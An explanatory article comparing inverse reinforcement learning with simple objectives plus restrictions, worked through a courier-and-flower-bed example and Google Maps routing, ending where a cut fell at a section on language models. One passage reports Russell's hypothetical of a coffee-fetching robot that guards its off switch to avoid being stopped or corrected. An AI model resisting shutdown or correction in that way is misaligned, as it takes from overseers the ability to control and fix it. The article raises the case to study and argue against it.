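# Inferring a reward function from human behaviour, compared with a simple objective and restricted actions

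## Rewards, policies and two ways to tell an AI what to do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or outcome, and the system tries to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use the method for robots, computer networks and games, and AI companies use it to train language models. In every case someone has to decide what earns reward, and people seldom want only one thing. A customer who wants a parcel delivered quickly, for example, also wants the flower bed left intact.

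A designer can handle the flower bed in two broad ways. One is to put everything people care about into the reward function. Hardly anyone can write such a function in full, so this usually means inferring it from what people do, choose and say. The other is to write a simple objective, a short reward function that measures one or a few outcomes, and to separately restrict what the system may do to achieve it. Both use the same mathematical model.

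### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a series of choices in a world that is partly random. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it as a bundle of five things:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P, R, \gamma)$$

- $S$ is the set of states, the situations the system can be in.
- $A$ is the set of actions. Some actions may be possible only in some states, and $A(s)$ stands for those available in state $s$.
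- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of ending up in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes.

"Markov" refers to the assumption in $P$ that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. If some of that history matters, the designer has to include it in the state.

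Gammelli and colleagues work through the example of a stockroom. The state is the number of items in stock (0, 1 or 2) and the action is how many more to order. After the order, customers want no items with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.2. Each item ordered costs 1, and any mismatch between stock and demand costs the square of the difference. (A cost is a negative reward.) The room holds at most two items, so when it is full, $A(s)$ contains only one action, ordering nothing.

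Suppose the stockroom is empty and one round remains. Ordering nothing costs $0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.5$ on average. Ordering one item costs $1 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.3$, and ordering two costs 3.1. So the best action is to order one.

"Order one item when the stockroom is empty, and otherwise nothing" is a policy: a rule that picks an action in each state. More generally a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so it can include some randomness. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its discounted rewards:

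$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 ten steps from now adds only about 3.5 to the return. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and with $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally. If a task never ends, the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, but the discounted sum stays finite as long as the individual rewards stay within a fixed range.

The same policy can produce many trajectories, and their returns can differ by chance, so it is natural to compare policies by their expected return, the average return across those trajectories. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's, whatever the starting state. Several policies can tie for optimal. In the stockroom, the order-one-when-empty rule is optimal over three rounds as well as one.

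An optimal policy depends only on the five items in the bundle. If the designer leaves something out of $R$, it gets zero weight, and an agent following an optimal policy will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in what $R$ measures.

### Everything in the reward, or a short reward with restrictions

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that a reward function can, in principle, capture everything people care about. Under his "reward hypothesis", "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify what must be true of a person's goals for the hypothesis to hold, rather than accept or reject it outright.

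One such requirement is continuity. Given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad must be exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes someone who breaks this rule because they consider one outcome so terrible that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Representing these preferences takes two numbers, because the system must compare options on safety first and consider ordinary reward only when safety is equal.

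Probably few people have preferences like this, since nearly everyone accepts a tiny risk of death to get across town. A strict ranking is also awkward because, as Shakerinava and colleagues point out, the smallest improvement in safety outweighs any gain in everything else. So although the argument shows that a single reward can fail, one can probably represent most everyday wants.

A more practical problem is choosing the right numbers for the reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a home-care robot with three morning tasks: reminding an elderly person to take their medication, helping them in and out of the shower, and making breakfast. A reward for finishing sooner is easy to write, but the quickest order may clash with what the household expects. Breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication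 follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over their coffee. Makarova and Abbas think that trying to balance speed against these expectations in a single reward would be full of pitfalls. They instead keep only the mission in the reward and state the norms separately, as rules that prohibit whole classes of behaviour. The robot then follows the best policy among those that obey the rules.

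This makes the reward simpler, but somebody still has to write down the household's conditions, such as "on most days" and "except on fasting days", and might forget one. That risk makes learning from people attractive. The designer can learn the whole reward function from recorded behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, or keep a written objective and learn only the restrictions.

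### Prohibitions, budgets and penalties

People use "restriction" for rules that work quite differently. A prohibition removes an action, however much reward it would earn. A budget leaves the action available but caps the expected total of some cost. A penalty also leaves the action available but subtracts a finite amount from the reward.

In terms of the MDP, a prohibition deletes an action from $A(s)$, much as the full stockroom ruled out further orders. A penalty changes $R$. A budget needs something extra, and the result is a constrained MDP. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains this as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others limit what policies can do. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes the problem like this for a single cost:

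$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of the cost, and $d$ is the cap.

An exercise in Bista's book shows how a cap on expected cost can change which policy is best. The first policy has an expected return of 90 and an expected cost of 12, while the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. The first is better when cost is unrestricted, but it exceeds the exercise's cap of 8, so the second is better once the cap applies.

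The designer could instead replace the budget with a penalty for each unit of cost. At a penalty of 2 per unit, the first policy scores $90 - 24 = 66$ and the second $70 - 10 = 60$, so the costlier policy still wins. At 3 per unit the scores are 54 and 55, so the second policy wins. The switch comes at about 2.86. A penalty can therefore have the same effect as a budget, but only if the designer sets it high enough, and how high depends on how much there is to gain from the costly behaviour. If the first policy had returned 100 rather than 90, a penalty of 3 would have been too low. Bista likewise points out that a system given a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes training methods that adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the cost is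 over the cap.

Budgets also have a gap, because they cap only the average cost. Suppose the system may choose between the two policies at random before each run. If it follows the first on three runs in seven and the second on the other four, the expected cost is exactly 8 and the expected return is about 78.6, well above 70. The best way to use the budget is therefore to run the high-cost policy nearly half the time. That is fine if the cost is electricity, but if it is injuries, meeting the average does little for the people hurt on the bad runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

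Only a prohibition rules out a particular act, and it does so even when the act would be a good idea.

### A courier with three routes

For example, an AI courier might carry parcels between two buildings by any of three routes. Its designer has a record of which routes a person took when doing the same job.

| Route | Ground | Time | Share of the person's trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | across a flower bed | 4 minutes | 10% |
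| B | along a path | 6 minutes | 80% |
| C | by road | 9 minutes | 10% |

As an MDP, this example has one state (at the door, parcel in hand) and three actions. Each trip is a single decision, so discounting plays no part. If the simple objective is "fewest minutes", the reward is minus the number of minutes, which gives $-4$ for A, $-6$ for B and $-9$ for C. The optimal policy takes route A on every trip, and would do so even if A were only one second faster than B.

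The person's average trip lasts $0.1 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 9 = 6.1$ minutes, 2.1 minutes longer than that of a courier that always cuts across the flower bed.

The objective counts only minutes and the raw record only lists the routes taken, so neither explains why the person mostly avoids A. The person may like the flowers, hate muddy shoes, remember the owner shouting at them, or not realise how much quicker A is. Each of these explanations fits a record of 10%, 80% and 10%. The one trip in ten that does cross the flower bed could also have different explanations, such as a rush job or a moment's carelessness.

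### Copying the person instead

A designer could use behaviour cloning, which copies what a person does without inferring why. The designer collects demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and trains a model such as a neural network to predict the person's action from the state. This is supervised learning, the same technique used to train programs to label photographs, and it involves no reward function. A courier trained this way would take A on about 10% of trips, B on 80% and C on 10%, so it would still trample the flowers on about one trip in ten.

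Gammelli and colleagues describe the method as simple, effective and widely applicable. Its best-known weakness is that small errors build up. A cloned driver drifts slightly off the person's usual line and reaches a position that is rare in the demonstrations. It predicts worse there, so it drifts further. One remedy is to let the clone drive, ask the person what they would have done in each situation it reached, and add the answers to the training data. This helps a good deal, but a person must be available to answer.

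More fundamentally, a clone learns the expert's actions but not the reasons for them. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. A robot that instead learned the expert's preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs could apply it on streets that appear in no demonstration.

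The courier could run into the same problem on its first day at a new pair of buildings, where the shortest route crosses a lawn. The record covers routes A, B and C and has no entry for lawns.

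## The case for inferring the reward from behaviour

If the courier knew why the person avoided the flower bed, that would help it decide what to do when it reached the lawn. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover those reasons as a reward function. Control engineers had worked on much the same problem since the 1960s, but the machine-learning version goes back to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell has since argued that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives.

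### Russell's argument against fixed objectives

In most AI research, the designer writes an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model and considers it a mistake. The model works for Go because the rules define what counts as winning. Russell thinks people have very little chance of writing a complete and correct objective outside such settings.

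Being good at a task doesn't help much with specifying its reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list things a driver trades off, such as speed, distance to other cars, distance to the kerb and how often to change lanes. Both of them could drive, but neither felt able to say confidently how much weight each should get. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

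A mistake in the objective would matter less if someone could correct it later, but Russell worries that a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent the correction. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to guard its off switch even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. He also doubts that restrictions would contain a capable machine, and compares devising them to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent.

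Russell would instead build machines whose purpose is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Russell counts choices, commands, requests and even inaction as evidence, as well as the vast written and filmed record of people doing things and other people reacting.

The uncertainty makes a difference only because the machine can find out more. Suppose cutting across the lawn would save the courier 3 minutes, and the courier assigns equal probability to the owner rating the damage at 1 minute or at 9. The average is 5, so with no further information the courier should go round, as it would if it were certain of 5. If it can ask, it will cross when the damage counts for 1, which gains 2 minutes, and go round otherwise. The average gain is 1 minute, so asking is worthwhile if it takes less than that. Russell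 applies similar reasoning to the off switch. A machine that is unsure what people want should take someone reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to do harm, which gives it a reason to leave the switch working.

A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. Plain IRL doesn't make this distinction. It also assumes that people are simply going about their business, although they can teach a robot deliberately. Russell and colleagues therefore extended IRL to a two-player game, which they now call an assistance game. The person and the machine both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is.

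Russell accepts a fixed objective when the machine's scope is narrow enough for people to specify everything relevant. Parr adds that inferring a reward is not obviously sensible in finance, where the costs and gains are already real quantities. Even if written objectives are bad, behaviour could be a poor substitute. Russell admits that people's actions don't always reflect what they want. For example, people lose chess games without meaning to. A machine would therefore need a good model of human error.

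### A compact description of behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000) turned the idea into working methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also had a more technical reason to prefer rewards to policies, which is that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted in Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In backgammon, for example, a policy has to cover about $10^{19}$ positions, while the reward is zero until the game ends and then a single number for the result.

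A reward function can describe route choices with far fewer numbers than a policy. In a town with 1,000 junctions and three exits from each, a reward function needs at most 3,000 numbers, one for each exit. A policy needs a probability for every combination of exit and destination, because the correct turn depends on where the driver is going. If every junction can be a destination, that makes 3 million numbers. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, give this difference in size as one of their reasons for learning a reward.

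With fewer numbers to estimate, the same data should go further. A reward should also carry over to new places better than a copied policy, as with the robot crossing a city. Abbeel and Ng say that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But this is an assumption, and it depends on describing the world with the right features. For the courier's three routes, the reward saves nothing, because a weight per minute and a weight per crossing replace only two free probabilities. The reward helps at the next pair of buildings, where the same two weights cover any route made of paths, roads and flower beds, though a lawn would need a third weight.

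### Making the person's choices optimal

Ng and Russell start by assuming that the person acts optimally. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the person's policy $\pi$. If that policy is optimal, no other action can have a higher $Q$ than the one the person takes:

$$Q(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

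With the policy fixed, each $Q$ is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so these are all linear inequalities. Unfortunately a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every one of them, because then nothing is better than anything else. Many other rewards satisfy them too. Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose the reward that separates the person's actions most clearly from the next-best ones:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \big[ Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,a) \big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |R(s)| \le R_{\max}$$

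Without the cap $R_{\max}$, one could widen the gaps forever by scaling up all the rewards. The term with $\lambda$ favours rewards that are zero in most states. The objective, the cap and the inequalities together form a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

For the courier, we assume the reward function subtracts $w_m$ for each minute and $w_f$ for each flower-bed crossing. The person usually chose route B, so we treat "always take B" as the policy. For B to be at least as good as A, the penalty for a crossing must be at least the penalty for the 2 minutes it saves, so $w_f \ge 2w_m$. For B to be at least as good as C, $w_m$ can't be negative. Optimality therefore shows only that avoiding a crossing is worth at least 2 minutes.

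Ng and Russell's linear programme for weighted features then chooses the weights, each capped at 1, that make the smaller of B's leads over A and C as large as possible. B leads A by $w_f - 2w_m$ and C by $3w_m$, so the best choice is $w_f = 1$ and $w_m = 0.2$. Both leads are then 0.6, and a crossing is worth 5 minutes. But the calculation used only the fact that B was the favourite, so the answer would still be 5 if the person had taken A on 1% of trips and C on 19%.

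### Matching the person's averages

A designer rarely knows a person's whole policy and usually has only some recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell give a third algorithm for this case, and Abbeel and Ng developed a similar one with a performance guarantee.

They describe each state by $k$ features, numbers between 0 and 1 such as whether the car is in the middle lane. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of the features it can expect to collect:

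$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The expected return is then just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. So if two policies have the same feature expectations, they earn the same return whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for a policy that matches the person's:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
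3. Stop if that margin is at most a small number $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, the designer can choose a policy from the list or mix several of them at random to get as close as possible to the person's averages, $\mu_E$. As long as the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1, the mixed policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies

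$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon$$

In other words, its return is within $\epsilon$ of the person's, even though nobody knows the weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm always stops, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also work out how many trajectories are enough to be sure of this with probability $1-\delta$:

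$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With two features scaled from 0 to 1 and only one decision per trip ($\gamma = 0$), it takes about 1,750 trips to be 95% sure of coming within 0.1. If the features leave out something the person cares about, the shortfall can grow in proportion to how much the omission distorts the reward.

Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never find the true weights. It is also not guaranteed to improve on the person. The only mixture of the courier's three routes that averages 6.1 minutes and 0.1 crossings is 10% A, 80% B and 10% C, so a courier that matched both averages exactly would trample the flowers as often as a clone would.

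### Treating choices as noisy

The margins in these methods treat the person's record as a clear winner that every alternative must fall short of. Rawat and Rust explain that this suits real demonstrations badly, because people are inconsistent and the features always miss something. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL, which makes better choices likelier without making them certain. If $f(\tau)$ stands for the feature totals of a trajectory $\tau$ and $\theta$ for the weights, the probability of that trajectory is

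$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau')}}$$

The name comes from how Ziebart's group derived this formula. Many probability distributions match the average features of the person's record. The group chose the one with the most entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. In a world without randomness, this distribution has exactly the exponential form above. A person whose choices follow this form, taking each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, is called Boltzmann-rational.

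Suppose the person in the courier example is Boltzmann-rational. They took B eight times as often as C, and the only difference between those routes is 3 minutes, so $e^{3w_m} = 8$ and a minute costs

$$w_m = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 8 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

They also took B eight times as often as A, although A is 2 minutes quicker. So $e^{w_f - 2w_m} = 8$, and a crossing costs

$$w_f = \ln 8 + 2\ln 2 = 5\ln 2 \approx 3.47$$

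Each extra minute halves the odds of taking a route, and one crossing is as bad as 5 extra minutes. The linear programme also gave 5, but only because the person took A and C equally often. If they had taken A on 1% of trips and C on 19%, this method would find a crossing as bad as about 11 extra minutes, because it uses how often the person took each route as well as which one they liked best.

A larger problem has too many trajectories for this sort of algebra, so the algorithm starts with a guess and improves it. It looks for the weights that make the record most probable, and the direction in which to change them is simple. The gradient of the log-likelihood, per trip, is the observed average of each feature minus the average the current weights predict:

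$$\nabla_\theta = \bar f_{\text{observed}} - \bar f_{\text{expected}}$$

With both weights at zero, all three routes are equally likely, so the expected averages are 6.33 minutes and 0.33 crossings. The person averaged 6.1 and 0.1. The difference is $-0.23$ for both features, so the first step gives minutes and crossings equal negative weights $\theta$, which makes them equally undesirable. Here is the result of a step of size 1, next to the final answer.

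| | Weight per minute | Weight per crossing | Predicted shares of A, B, C | Average minutes | Crossings per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.33 | 0.33 |
| After one step | −0.23 | −0.23 | 46%, 36%, 18% | 5.62 | 0.46 |
| Final answer | −0.69 | −3.47 | 10%, 80%, 10% | 6.10 | 0.10 |

The first step makes the prediction for crossings worse, because a penalty on minutes favours the shortest route. The next step therefore raises the penalty for a crossing and lowers the penalty for a minute. With small enough steps, the process converges to the values in the final row, because the log-likelihood has only one peak.

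When a task involves many decisions, each update takes two passes. A backward pass works out how good each action is, including everything that may follow it, and from that the probability of each choice. A forward pass uses those probabilities to work out how often the person would visit each state, and from that the expected features. When outcomes depended partly on chance, the 2008 version was biased towards risky choices because it counted the world's randomness as part of the entropy. A 2010 version from Ziebart's group counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

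Given these weights, the optimal policy is to take B every time. The courier would average 6 minutes with no crossings, which is both faster than the person and fewer crossings. Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, lists the chance of outperforming the demonstrator among the benefits of knowing the reward. But always taking B is an improvement only if the person's trips across the flower bed were lapses rather than urgent deliveries.

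### Keeping several rewards in play

Maximum entropy IRL gives the same answer for ten trips as for ten million, provided the proportions are the same. A designer would presumably want to know which it was. Ramachandran and Amir dealt with this in 2007 by treating the problem as Bayesian inference. Their method starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function $R$, and updates it using the demonstrations $D$:

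$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R)$$

For example, suppose each minute lowers the reward by $\ln 2$ and a crossing is worth either 5 minutes or 3. If it is worth 5, the predicted shares are 10%, 80% and 10%, as before. If it is worth 3, they are about 31%, 62% and 8%. Ten trips with one A, eight Bs and one C are 3.4 times as probable if the crossing is worth 5 minutes as they are if it is worth 3. So if the two values started out equally likely, the 5-minute value has a probability of 78% after those ten trips. After 100 trips in the same proportions, the odds in its favour are more than 200,000 to one.

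Real problems have a continuous range of possible rewards and usually no formula for the updated probabilities, so Ramachandran and Amir's method draws a large sample of plausible rewards. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly makes a small random change to a candidate reward and is more likely to keep changes that fit the data.

Their model of the person also differs slightly from Ziebart's. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who use the same model, write the probability of a choice as

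$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally from then on, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. So the person may slip now but plans as though they will never slip again. In maximum entropy IRL the value of an action already allows for the random choices to come. The two models agree about the courier, which makes only one decision per trip.

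A distribution over plausible rewards is useful when the courier reaches the lawn. No recorded trip crosses a lawn, so the probabilities for its weight are unchanged from the prior, and the designer can see that the data have no bearing on it. The courier could then act cautiously or ask. Bajgar and colleagues use the distribution both to produce cautious policies and to choose which demonstration to request next.

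### Training a reward and a policy against each other

Ziebart's backward pass needs to know the transition probabilities, which a designer often doesn't. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which needs only samples of behaviour. It trains two models at once. One is a discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that an action came from the person rather than from the policy. The other is the policy, which earns reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the person. Rawat and Rust write the whole thing as a single formula:

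$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The last term, the policy's entropy, rewards some randomness. The best discriminator compares how often each action appears in the two sets of samples. If the courier starts by choosing routes at random, the discriminator gives B a score of $0.8/(0.8 + 0.33) = 0.71$ and gives A and C 0.23 each, so the courier learns to take B more often. Without the entropy term, training ends when the courier matches the person and all three routes score 0.5. GAIL has then produced a good imitation, but because the scores are equal, they provide no reward worth reusing in another building. Rawat and Rust add that in longer tasks the scores also depend on how often the policy reaches each state, which makes them specific to the training environment.

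Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, aims to produce a reward that does carry over. It gives the discriminator a particular form:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ is meant to hold the reward for the action itself, while $h$ accounts for the advantage of being in a good position, which depends on the environment. When the policy matches the person and $D$ is 0.5, $f$ must equal $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. For the courier, that is $\ln 0.8$ for B and $\ln 0.1$ for A and C, a gap of $\ln 8$, or $3 \ln 2$. The weights from maximum entropy IRL give the same gap, with a reward of $-6\ln 2$ for B and $-9\ln 2$ for each of the other two routes.

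The proof that AIRL separates the two parts correctly assumes a world without chance events and a reward that depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust say that the separation is otherwise approximate, and that economic problems rarely meet these conditions. The courier example doesn't meet the second condition if the reward depends on the choice of route.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues used IRL to recommend routes in Google Maps. Their states were about 200 million road segments, and the actions were turns from one segment to the next. They took two weeks of trips from people using navigation and removed those with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. They trained on 110 million routes and tested on another 10 million, counting a recommendation as correct only if it matched the person's route exactly.

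The paper compared the inferred reward with two hand-written ones. One minimised predicted travel time. The other added penalties, which engineers had tuned by hand, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The courier has a similar choice between counting minutes, counting minutes with penalties, and inferring the weights.

| Reward function | Exact matches, driving worldwide | Exact matches, two-wheelers in test cities |
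|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Inferred | 49.6% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative improvement over the hand-tuned version of about 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers. The gains in the table are 7 and 11 percentage points. The hand-tuned penalties didn't help for two-wheelers, which supports Russell's view that people don't write objectives well.

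The choice of algorithm mattered less than the size of the reward model. In the nine cities used to compare several methods, maximum entropy IRL, a Bayesian method and the paper's new algorithm all got about 50% of drives right with the largest reward model. The hand-tuned penalties got 42.7% right in those cities. A neural network with 144,000 parameters, which scores roads by features such as surface and speed limit, raised this to 46.3%. Adding a separate number for every road segment, for 360 million parameters in all, raised it to 50.3%.

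So more than half of the improvement came from numbers that each apply to one stretch of road. Some of them correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, and the model learned to cancel the penalty. This is useful to drivers there, but a separate number for each road is not really the compact description Ng and Russell had in mind, and it would not help on a road with no recorded trips.

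The system isn't a pure case of inference either. Every inferred model started from the hand-tuned penalties and adjusted them, and turns that the road network doesn't allow have a reward of minus infinity, which in effect prohibits them. It is also unclear what the test measures, because the drivers had navigation switched on and part of the record presumably reflects routes the app had already suggested. Barnes and colleagues expect that some of the learned rewards don't reflect what users want, because the filters can't remove every poor route.

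### Planning inside every update

The main practical drawback of IRL is how much computation it requires. Most methods have to solve a planning problem every time they adjust the reward, because they must work out what behaviour the reward predicts before they can compare it with the person's.

The standard way to plan is to sweep repeatedly through all the states and update the value of each. Rawat and Rust estimate that the number of operations in a sweep is roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 4 million operations. At a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 460 sweeps to reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size. Each adjustment to the reward therefore takes nearly 2 billion operations, and training may need thousands of adjustments. Road networks need less computation because each segment leads to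 only a few others. Even so, the worldwide Google model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over many graphics processors.

Barnes and colleagues reduced the computation needed for planning by changing their model of the driver. Maximum entropy IRL considers every possible route to the destination. Their algorithm does this only for the next few steps and assumes the driver takes the single best route after that, which an ordinary shortest-path search finds quickly. Looking ten steps ahead gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. They suspect it was more accurate because people also plan the next stretch carefully and the rest only roughly. Merging road segments that had only one exit and rearranging the busiest junctions made training another 2.7 times faster. After training, the system can store a reward for every turn and answer requests with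 a normal route search.

Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method for robots, saves time by running only a few rounds of planning between adjustments. Some newer methods take planning out of the loop altogether. Bajgar and colleagues estimate the $Q^*$ values directly from the person's choices and then work backwards to the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

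For example, if an action is worth 7 in total and the best continuation is worth 5, with a discount factor of 0.9, the action's immediate reward must be $7 - 0.9 \times 5 = 2.5$. Computing the reward from $Q^*$ takes one subtraction, whereas computing $Q^*$ from the rewards means solving the whole planning problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, avoid the loop in another way. They derive a formula for the average of a bounded set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and estimate it from recorded demonstrations alone. The only planning left is to find the best policy for that average in the new setting.

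Neither approach has been tested on a problem nearly as large as the road network. Lazzati and Metelli tested theirs in numerical simulations. Bajgar and colleagues' method is the first Bayesian one to learn from raw pixels, and they tested it on small grid worlds, a lunar-landing simulator, simulated highway driving and two Atari games. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no published application larger than Google Maps.

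## Building a reward from comparisons, draft rewards and stated preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of somebody doing the task. There are some tasks that nobody can demonstrate, and the records of others have gaps, as with the lawn that no recorded trip crosses. But people can often judge how well a task was done even if they can't demonstrate it themselves. For example, someone who has never carried a parcel across the lawn can still watch two trips and say which they prefer.

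### Learning from comparisons

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the usual model of such answers, the Bradley–Terry formula, from noisy choice. Suppose a person has to pick between options $a$ and $a'$ in situation $s$. Each option has a reward, but the person's impression of it is off by a random amount, and they pick whichever seems better at that moment. If the two errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that they prefer $a$ is

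$$P(a \succ a') = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + e^{r(s,a')}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with only two options. In the courier example, each extra minute halved the odds of taking a route and a crossing was as bad as 5 extra minutes, so the person should prefer route B to route A in eight comparisons out of nine. The designer can now ask about the lawn too. Suppose crossing it saves 3 minutes, but the person prefers going round it in two comparisons out of three. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a difference of one minute, so damaging the lawn is as bad as 4 extra minutes.

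For larger problems the reward is usually a neural network, which the designer trains to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred in situation $x$ and $y_l$ is the other one, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The network learns most from the comparisons it predicted wrongly. If it scores the preferred response 1 and the other 2, it gives the person's choice a probability of only 27%, and training adjusts the gap between the scores in proportion to the remaining 73%. If the scores are 3 and 0, the adjustment is proportional to only about 5%. Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward is unique only if the designer fixes the score of some reference option.

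In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made this a practical way to train AI systems. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The team trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, so the clips showed the system's current behaviour. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. It would be hard to write a reward function for a backflip, and nobody could have demonstrated the movement with the robot's body.

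### From comparisons to language models

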